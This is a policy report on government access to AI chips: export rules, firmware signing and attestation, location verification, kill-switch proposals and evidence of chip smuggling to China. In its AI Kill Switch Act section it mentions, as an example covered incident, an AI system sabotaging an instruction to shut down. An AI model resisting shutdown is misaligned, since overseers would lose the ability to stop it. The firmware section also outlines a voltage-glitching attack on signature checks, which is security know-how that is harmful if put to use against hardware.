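# Government access to and control over commercial AI chips: security costs and the case for verification

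## AI chips and the points at which a government could reach them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The best known are data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia, such as the H100. Developers of large models run thousands of these chips together. Because the models have military as well as civilian uses, governments want to know who owns the chips, where they are and what runs on them. Some officials and researchers also want the hardware to include a way to check a chip's location, read what it is doing, or stop it. Whether that is wise depends partly on how companies make and run the chips, and on who can already access them.

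The United States already controls who may buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the modelling of nuclear explosions as one example of what fast chips make possible. Sellers need a BIS licence to ship a controlled chip to a listed country. The rules on advanced AI chips for China date from October 2022, and BIS has widened them in several rounds. Until November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for any country if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another restricted state. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil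 and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in restricted states. Policy has also loosened at times. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a change that lets approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, with 25 percent going to the United States. All these rules apply to sellers, buyers and data-centre operators, and none requires changes to the chip itself.

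### From design to data centre

An H100 begins as a design at Nvidia. Designing a leading AI chip at the 5-nanometre generation of manufacturing costs upwards of $500 million, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The designers decide which circuits exist, so a capability added at this stage can go deepest into the chip and be hardest to remove later. The H100 already has some of what a regulator might want, including counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that engineers designed such counters for debugging and that a regulator could adapt them by adding limits tied to a licence, though they would be weak against someone determined to cheat. A government with authority over the designer could require circuits of this kind by law.

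Nvidia sends its chip designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon using photomasks, the stencils for each layer. The foundry holds the complete pattern and could in principle alter it. During manufacture, each H100 also receives a unique secret number, burned into tiny fuses, that cannot change afterwards. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reports that only one small processor inside the chip can read this "Device Identity Key". If someone managed to copy the key during manufacture, they could make another machine pass itself off as that chip.

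The US government already intervenes at this stage by regulating the foundry's customers. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires both kinds of firm to have a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status with BIS.

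Packaging joins the bare silicon to stacks of memory and encloses them in protective layers. According to Gu and colleagues, probing the connections after this is difficult and would quite likely destroy the chip. Packaging is therefore the last convenient stage for putting anything inside, and a natural one for adding a protective enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers a tamper-evident enclosure, which lets an inspector see whether someone has interfered with it, and a stronger one that permanently disables the chip if someone tries.

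The packaged chip then goes onto a circuit board and into a server, alongside parts from other companies. These include a network card, a management controller that lets administrators supervise the machine separately from its main software, and, on some boards, a security controller from the American firm Microchip that helps check the first code the chip runs. A government could reach the chip through any of these parts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a replacement network card could monitor what passes in and out of the AI chip, and that a third party might be able to build it with little help from Nvidia. However, an owner can detach an added part more easily than a circuit in the silicon.

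Server makers sell to distributors, cloud companies and data centres, some of which sell on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips had gone astray with "our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Huang added that servers often sit in their boxes at data centres for weeks or months. A chip without power cannot send any information, so until the servers are switched on, a government or vendor has to rely on paperwork, customs checks and inspectors who open the boxes. Nvidia tried such inspections with Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling. Megaspeed blocked some of them, and Nvidia put it on a no-sale list.

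Once a data centre switches the server on, its operator controls the power, the network connection and the software on the host computer. In ordinary operation, the operator's administrators can also read and change the chip's memory and many of its control settings. Nvidia offers an optional mode, confidential computing, that blocks most of this access for tenants who want to keep their data hidden from the operator. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers in that mode, 99.78 percent of the fields read as zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia publishes no full documentation, so they could not establish what all of those fields do and asked the company to explain them. At this last stage, a government reaches the chips through the operator. It can inspect the building, demand records, or make a licence conditional on who rents the machines.

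### Firmware, signing keys, secure boot and attestation

Firmware is the low-level code that makes a device work, beneath the operating system and other programs. An AI chip contains several small processors that handle start-up, security and routine management. These processors run firmware, and anyone who controls it can control much of what the chip does.

Chip makers protect firmware with digital signatures. The maker uses a secret number, the signing key, to compute a signature for each firmware file. The chip holds a matching public number that can only check signatures. If anybody alters the file, the old signature no longer matches, and nobody can make a valid new one without the signing key.

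Secure boot applies this check every time the chip starts. On the H100, permanent code in the first security processor checks that processor's firmware, as does the Microchip controller on boards that have one. The first processor then checks the code for the next, which starts only if the signature is valid, and so on until the chip is ready for work. Some devices add rollback protection, which stores a version number in secure memory and refuses older firmware so that an attacker cannot reinstall a release with a known flaw. These measures do not reliably stop an attacker with physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common attack, in which the attacker substitutes altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which can make the check wrongly succeed on a device without protection against such glitches.

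Attestation extends the idea to an observer elsewhere. The chip produces what *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, so that a remote party can check what is running before trusting it with data. A measurement here is a hash, a short number computed from a file, which comes out differently if the file changes. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the procedure on the H100:

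1. At start-up the chip mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware and derives an attestation key from the result.
2. The verifier, a program on the customer's side, checks a chain of five certificates that leads from that key to Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks an Nvidia online service whether any of them has lost its validity.
3. The verifier requests a report, which the chip signs with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component.
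4. The verifier fetches the correct values from another Nvidia service and compares. If any record differs, it concludes that the chip is not in the expected state.

A successful check shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved code, but not where the chip is or who is using it. Every step also relies on Nvidia, which vouches for the keys and supplies the reference values, so an observer who doubts Nvidia gains little from the result.

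### The power that makers already hold

These arrangements leave the maker with considerable power over a chip after the sale. An H100 accepts only firmware signed with Nvidia's key, so the owner cannot substitute its own. Outside researchers cannot read most of the firmware Nvidia supplies. Nvidia could add a restriction through a firmware update, just as it fixes faults. Petrie and Aarne give a simple example that might work on chips already in use, in which the firmware stops the chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its authorisation. The makers of other components on the board are in the same position as Nvidia, since they supply the firmware for those components.

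The power is limited because operators install the drivers. Nvidia bundles much of the H100's firmware with the driver, the program through which the host computer runs the chip, so an operator content with the current version can presumably decline the next one and go without its security fixes. Nvidia's certificates give it even less control. If the company revoked one, the chip would fail attestation, but nothing in the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe would stop the chip from computing in ordinary mode.

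A vendor can also exert control through its commercial terms. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. Nvidia said the results would be used in Commerce Department audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. At the time of the announcement, Congress was still debating whether to require anything similar.

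A government that wanted access could direct a chipmaker to use the powers it already has. This would be quick, but the access would have the same weaknesses as those powers. The government could instead require new circuits, which would take years.

### Why control through hardware is conceivable

AI chips suit government control better than most goods. Ansari lists three properties that make computing power easier to regulate than data or algorithms: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count the operations that chips perform. The second property depends on how few companies can make the chips. According to CSIS, TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. TSMC in turn depends on specialised equipment such as the lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML. A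 requirement on a handful of designers and one foundry would therefore cover most new AI chips, whatever their destination. American law can extend that far through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept its worldwide scope for advanced chips.

One problem with the idea is how long it would take. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Using a figure from the research institute Epoch AI, they then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. Chips already in data centres would never have the circuits. Ansari expects manufacturing to become less concentrated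 over a similar period. If so, the hardware could be ready at about the time the few points of control were disappearing.

### The dispute, and two purposes

Supporters of built-in controls start from the problem of tracking chips after they are sold. Export rules depend on someone being able to check where a chip ends up and who uses it, but Ansari finds that the rules provide no way to do this. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks compulsory. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a further bill that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

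Opponents hold that any such access weakens the chip for everyone who depends on it. NVIDIA argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that hackers and hostile states would exploit hidden or remote controls, and that such controls would destroy trust in American technology. It accepts monitoring software that customers knowingly agree to run. CSIS also raises the concern that foreign buyers would turn to suppliers whose products come without American enforcement.

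Governments have two different purposes for controlling AI chips, though both camps often argue as if there were only one. The first is to enforce a single country's export rules. The United States writes the rule, has authority over the company that designs the chip, and wants to catch owners or resellers abroad who may be lying. It needs to know where a chip is and who is using it, and it does not need the smuggler's agreement. China's government is not a party to this arrangement and has strong reason to distrust it.

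The second purpose is to verify an agreement between countries, such as a limit on how large a model anyone may train. Each government would need evidence about the computing done in the other's data centres, and would have to allow the same verification equipment into its own. A chip controlled by the US government would be useless for this, because China could not trust its reports or safely install it. Petrie and Aarne note that a cloud company might do the checking under domestic regulation, but that rival states may have no intermediary they would all trust with such a close view of their AI programmes. They propose hardware with openly published designs that every party can audit, and rules that change only when enough of the parties named in advance approve.

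## Backdoors, kill switches, tracking and attestation told apart

Backdoors, kill switches, spyware and location checks work differently, and misusing each would do a different kind of damage. A government could want one and have no use for the others. Much of the public argument still treats them as one thing, and the title of NVIDIA's objection lists the first three together.

A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections and that the owner does not know about or does not control, for example a secret password that lets a stranger install code on a server. Remote disablement, popularly called a "kill switch", means stopping or slowing a chip from a distance without its owner's agreement. Whoever controls the chip might send a stop command or decline to renew an expiring licence, a signed permission that the chip needs to keep running. Geofencing is a related idea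 in which the chip stops or slows down once it leaves a permitted area.

Location verification is any method of checking where a chip is. The methods range from an inspector counting servers to ping-based location verification, in which a server at a known place times the chip's reply. Politicians and journalists usually call it tracking, which suggests a continuous trace, though not all of these methods provide one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

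Ping-based checks rely on attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and software, because timing a reply is pointless unless the server knows which chip replied. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a server sending a signal and the chip answering with its authenticated identity. The Chip Security Act uses the word "attestation" differently. In its June 2026 version, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), an attestation is a trusted company's periodic assurance that it can account for all its chips, and the chips themselves play no part in making it.

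Mandated access is the broadest of these terms. It covers any case where a law requires a chip's maker or owner to provide a way to read from the chip or act on it. The law could require a location check, a kill switch or a backdoor, so how intrusive the access is depends on which one it requires.

### How the public dispute mixes them up

The two camps define "backdoor" differently. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, uses the word for any "deliberately engineered vulnerability", which covers nearly every mandated control, including those that Congress debates and publishes. Supporters of location checks use it more narrowly. In Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a backdoor gives "hidden, undocumented system access", so no published control can be one. Neither definition helps much in judging how dangerous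 a particular control is.

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act does not mandate a kill switch for semiconductors, contrary to another claim in the CyberScoop article. It requires a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and it would accept on-site audits, company assurances or ping-based checks. Under another clause, the Act cannot be read as an instruction to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. Infobae points out that the Act would give officials no way to turn off a chip even if they discovered that it had been smuggled.

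The critics had some grounds for their reading. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier version of the bill that ordered a study of further mechanisms. These would have checked what a chip was computing, or changed how it worked by reducing its performance or adding a kill switch.

Supporters overstate their case too. The Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause says only that the Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require such things, and it leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged. The clause does not use the word "backdoor"; its closest phrase refers to mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of the chip. A kill switch would therefore need another legal basis,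 such as the licensing bill that Representative Foster plans for next year. The wording could still change slightly. In early December 2026, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill with minimal changes, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" and reports that it now demands that some customers run location software. These statements are compatible only because the denial is limited to secret tracking and the customers know about the software.

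### Three kinds of harm

Security engineers sort damage to a computer system into three kinds. Loss of confidentiality means someone reads data they should not see. Loss of integrity means someone alters the data or the computation, so the results are wrong. Loss of availability means the system stops or slows down when its owner needs it. The CyberScoop article notes that the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, endangered confidentiality, whereas a compulsory shutdown capability endangers availability.

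A location check mainly threatens confidentiality, and only slightly if it works as its supporters describe. The Action Fund says that ping-based checks would place a chip within about 50 miles and show nothing about its work, and that the data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But the June 2026 version of the Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip it covers. Monitoring software can also collect more than location. The Action Fund concedes that power readings, which operators already gather, could reveal when a company is training a model.

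Attestation discloses a chip's identity and software versions, which modestly reduces confidentiality. Someone who stole the attestation keys could deceive the verifier but would not gain control of the chip. Tying attestation to a penalty increases the risk. If a chip cannot run without a valid result, for example, a fault in the verification service makes the chip unavailable.

Remote disablement directly threatens availability. An expiring licence can do so even without an attacker, since a chip might stop because the licensing office was offline. NVIDIA points out that its processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, which is a good reason to keep kill switches out of general-purpose hardware. It is a weaker argument against rules that cover only data-centre chips, and the Chip Security Act exempts processors not designed or marketed for data centres,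 as well as every chip inside the United States.

To damage integrity, an intruder has to change what the chip executes. A backdoor that accepts new code would allow this, as would a stolen firmware-signing key. Such access is the most dangerous kind because code with enough control over a chip can read its data, falsify its results and shut it down. A company training a model might notice a stopped chip within minutes, but slightly wrong arithmetic could go unnoticed for much longer.

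### Five tests

These differences suggest five questions to ask of any proposed access:

1. Is it disclosed? The owner should know that the access exists. It is better still if outsiders can inspect the code.
2. Did the owner consent? An owner can know about a control without having agreed to it, and agreement means little if every seller insists on the same terms.
3. Can it only read, or can it also act? Access that only reads threatens confidentiality. Access that acts can threaten integrity and availability as well.
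4. Who holds the key? This means whatever secret or account authorises the access. It might belong to the owner, the maker, a government, or several parties who must agree.
5. Can the owner remove or patch it? If so, the owner has a remedy when somebody finds a flaw or steals the key.

The tests measure how far an owner has to trust someone else, not whether a control is worth having. An enforcement agency will sometimes want a control that does badly on them, such as a location check that the owner cannot uninstall, because a check that smugglers can uninstall will catch only the careless ones.

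A monitoring program that only reads data today could gain the ability to act through an automatic update from its vendor. A test of whether the program can only read or can also act therefore has to cover the update channel as well as the program's current version.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers (Maritime Professional, *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge said the trackers were used only in selected shipments under investigation. Five other people, all in the supply chain, knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one 2024 case there were large ones on the boxes and smaller ones inside both the packaging and the servers. Reuters could not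 establish how often investigators used them.

This is the clearest case of hidden access considered here. One source told Reuters that agents sometimes obtain a judge's warrant and sometimes only administrative approval. They may get the consent of a company that is not itself under suspicion, or act without its knowledge. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative.

The trackers pose little danger to the chips. Reuters describes devices that report a location, and nothing in its account suggests that they connect to a chip's circuits or read its data. They are not backdoors, because they offer no way into the computer. They are also easy to remove once found, so the method depended on secrecy, which had already begun to fail. Two China-based resellers said they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and a court document in a smuggling case quotes one conspirator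 telling another to look carefully for one.

### Phones and remote wipe

Supporters of location checks often cite phones as a precedent. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports their argument that iPhones already have location functions and can even be disabled remotely if stolen. NVIDIA replies that "find my phone" and "remote wipe" are not precedents because they are optional software under the user's control. It says a kill switch is like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

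NVIDIA is right that phones and chips differ in who controls the function. A phone's owner sends the command that stops a thief from using it. The holder of a diverted chip has probably paid for it, and someone else would send the command. The phone comparison shows that companies can build such functions into ordinary products, but it doesn't show that buyers would accept them under a government's control.

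The parking-brake comparison fits remote disablement but not a location check, which is more like a car reporting which country it is in. The Action Fund argues that a location check passes NVIDIA's own standard, quoting the company as saying that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. But the quotation leaves out NVIDIA's first word, "optional". A location check required by law would not be optional, even if the owner installed and ran the software.

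### Monitoring software that becomes a condition of sale

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's chip-tracking tool, shows how the same technology can go from optional to required. When news of its location feature emerged in late 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional update that customers could install. The November 2026 requirement to use the tool covers "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

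The software still does well on disclosure and read-only access. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that collects data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Consent is now much weaker, because a neocloud that refuses the program might struggle to buy the chips its business depends on. It could presumably also uninstall the program, but the consequences are unclear. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

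This is not yet mandated access, because the requirement comes from a supplier rather than a law. It could become mandated access without any change to the code if the Chip Security Act passed and the Commerce Department accepted Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply.

### An expiring licence in the contract

A licence check that is disclosed in the sales contract is not a backdoor. Suppose the contract states that a chip will stop unless an authority renews its licence every month. The buyer knows this and has signed the contract, and the check is one of the chip's normal functions, so nobody is bypassing its protections. Foster's proposal is similar. Infobae reports that it would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online.

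Requiring a chip to have a renewed licence to keep working is still a form of remote disablement. The buyer has accepted that licences expire, but not any particular refusal to renew one. If the law required every maker to include the same check, the buyer's agreement would show little more than a need for chips. The check also has to fail the removal test, because it would not restrain an owner who could delete it. The risk depends largely on who holds the key that signs the licences and what happens if the holder makes a mistake.

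### The maker's ordinary update key

Vendor-signed firmware, which almost every owner already accepts, does worst on several of the tests. Nvidia discloses that an H100 runs only firmware signed with Nvidia's key, but it does not disclose most of the code. A malicious update could damage confidentiality, integrity and availability at once, and the owner's main defence is to decline updates.

The update key is not a backdoor under the definition used here, because updates pass through the chip's normal protections. Owners accept the key mostly because they expect Nvidia to use it in their interest, since a company that sabotaged its customers would soon lose them. A secret government order to Nvidia would remove that assurance without changing the hardware, and the result would be a true backdoor installed through an ordinary update.

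### Where the AI Kill Switch Act fits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, differs from these cases despite its name, because it concerns AI companies shutting down their own systems. It covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

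The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after a "covered incident". Examples include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

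The bill places no duty on chipmakers as such. The provision closest to hardware concerns reducing a system's "compute allocation", which a company could do by assigning the system fewer machines. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would have no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. The bill would become a chip control if it gave officials such a switch, or let them order Nvidia to stop the chips a model runs on.

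CyberScoop's "backdoor" label fits the bill badly, because a company that hosts a model on its own servers can already turn it off. The bill would require the company to keep that ability and use it when ordered. The article's concern about availability is more reasonable, since banks or power companies that relied on a model could lose it suddenly. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in January.

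### The cases compared

| Case | Disclosed? | Did the owner consent? | Read or act? | Who holds the key? | Can the owner remove or patch it? | Main harm if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker hidden in a shipment | No | Usually not | Read | Investigators | Yes, if found | Confidentiality (location only) |
| Phone location and remote wipe | Yes | Yes | Both | The owner, through an account with the maker | Yes, by switching it off | Confidentiality and availability |
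| Fleet Intelligence as an option | Yes | Yes | Read | Owner installs it; Nvidia runs the service | Yes | Confidentiality |
| Fleet Intelligence as a requirement | Yes | Only as a condition of supply | Read | Owner installs it; Nvidia runs the service | Probably, with unknown consequences | Confidentiality |
| Expiring licence in the contract | Yes | Yes, but weakly if every seller requires it | Act | Whoever signs the licences | No | Availability |
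| Maker's update key | The key, yes; most of the code, no | By buying the chip | Both | The maker | No, but the owner can decline updates | All three |

Shipment trackers are hidden, as is anything undocumented that a maker puts into its firmware. Access is no longer hidden once the owner knows what it is and what it can do. If the owner still cannot refuse or remove it without losing the chip or the supply of new ones, it is better described as imposed. The expiring licence and the compulsory version of Fleet Intelligence are both imposed in this sense. The distinction matters because publishing the code and inviting outside audits would address a complaint about secrecy but would not let an owner refuse an imposed control.

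## Why export enforcers want to know where chips are

The argument for using location checks in export enforcement depends on five claims:

1. The export rules protect American security.
2. Smugglers divert enough chips to weaken those rules.
3. Paperwork and inspectors cannot catch the smugglers.
4. Location checks would catch them.
5. No cheaper method works as well.

The argument needs all five, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

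### Whether the rules protect security

Supporters of the rules mostly cite military risk. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, its chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The House's select committee on China had already concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. If that is right, the restricted chips helped DeepSeek, though it might have been able to build the model with other chips.

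The government's own licensing decisions make this claim harder to defend. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. But a government willing to license that many chips to such buyers can't easily argue that a smaller number of smuggled chips is a grave danger.

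The best reply is that smugglers can supply chips that no Chinese buyer can get a licence for. Eastland notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, the most advanced chip the administration has allowed Chinese customers to buy. The security argument is therefore much stronger for the newest chips than for AI chips in general.

### How many chips smugglers divert

The most widely quoted estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. It comes from the Washington think tank CNAS and is the middle of a range that runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because smugglers keep their sales secret, so estimates have to rely on the cases that reporters and investigators happen to find.

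Even 10,000 chips is a lot by the government's own measure. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies above about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Criminal cases suggest that the true number of smuggled chips is well above the low estimate. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) appears to describe the same case, and reports the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including the server, each billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips. A conspiracy worth several billion would therefore involve more chips than the low estimate for all of 2024,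 although prosecutors still have to prove the charges and the sales may have taken place over several years. An earlier case, from November 2025, concerned an alleged smuggling route through Thailand and Malaysia.

Nvidia long played down chip diversion. In early October 2026, according to Infobae, it said the diversion found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That comparison excludes any undetected smuggling.

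Nvidia's position changed on 3 December, when Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). NextShark's *Jensen Huang says for first time Nvidia chips get smuggled to China* (2026), citing NPR, reports that this was the first time Huang had publicly acknowledged smuggling, which he had long denied. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having sworn that there was no evidence of smuggling when newspapers were already reporting it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

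The admission confirms that smuggling happens but gives little indication of its scale. Based on the evidence, tens of thousands of chips a year seems a reasonable estimate, though the total could be several times higher.

### What paperwork and inspectors miss

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, is a good test of the existing methods. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper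 procedure. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them.

After about two years, the public still does not know where all the chips are. Warren told the Senate hearing that some had reportedly turned up illegally in data centres and in a data-centre project in Shanghai. According to The Korea Times, Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

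Sales records could show only what Megaspeed had bought, and inspectors could see what was in a building only on the day they visited, if the company let them in. A working location check would have given investigators regular evidence of where the chips were at other times. But officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and better location data would not have made them act any sooner.

Inspections also work badly when the operator knows the date. Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, points out in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act lists "periodic" audits but does not require random ones, so a dishonest operator could move things before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

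Prosecutors have built several smuggling cases with the existing methods, but these methods seem to work slowly, and often only after the chips have gone. Huang made a similar concession in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), describing smuggling as too complex for any one company to stop.

### What a location check would add

A location check would mostly give enforcers a list of chips that don't reply. A smuggler who knew about the check would keep the chip off the internet or block its messages, so enforcers would rarely catch a chip replying from Shanghai. The list would also include chips that are broken or still in their boxes waiting for installation.

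Inspectors could still use the list to decide which customers to visit first. If all of a reseller's chips stopped responding a month after delivery, inspectors could ask the reseller to explain, and Nvidia could refuse to sell it more chips. Location checks would therefore make inspections more productive, but they would not replace inspections or bring back chips that had already crossed the border.

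The chip industry has questioned whether even this is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it but never put anything in writing, according to Infobae's report of an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not confirm the account or answer requests for comment.

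Foster's story is second-hand and comes from someone who wants the bill to pass, so it should not count for much alone. Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. The company now requires some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, and Huang's written statement describes the software as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. It is therefore hard to call location verification "infeasible" when customers cooperate, though "untested" is still fair for the customers who matter most to enforcers, those trying to deceive the server.

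Whether a cheaper method would work as well depends on who runs the chips. An American cloud company that operates its own data centres abroad can count its chips and has a lot to lose by lying, so its signed assurance may be enough. The same assurance from a small reseller is much less reliable. For such customers, timed signals may be the best value, and Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute, found them the cheapest of the Act's options. Host countries could also help. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. Operators could lie about both, but a false power figure would be easier to catch because the electricity supplier keeps its own records.

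### The Chip Security Act, clause by clause

The latest full public text of the Act is the June 2026 version, which its House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether they have gone to a "destination of concern", meaning any country under a US arms embargo and any other the Commerce Department names.

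The Act covers chips and computers under certain entries of the export-control list, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. It exempts central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic. The duty falls on designers such as Nvidia, not foundries that only manufacture their designs. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad would probably not be covered until it was next re-exported or transferred.

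The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or stock counts at the approved site;
- periodic assurances that every chip is accounted for, from a company based in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable (an American company must also certify that it has continuous control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips);
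- timed signals to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Commerce Department chooses among these methods and can vary its requirements by region and company. It could require timed signals from resellers in one country and accept assurances from American cloud companies in another, which fits the evidence on where each method works.

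Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to use, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue a final rule. If the Act became law in December 2026, the requirement could take effect as late as December 2027. The original bill allowed 180 days. Rehman assumes that industry pressure led to the longer timeline and argues that AI is moving too fast for such a delay.

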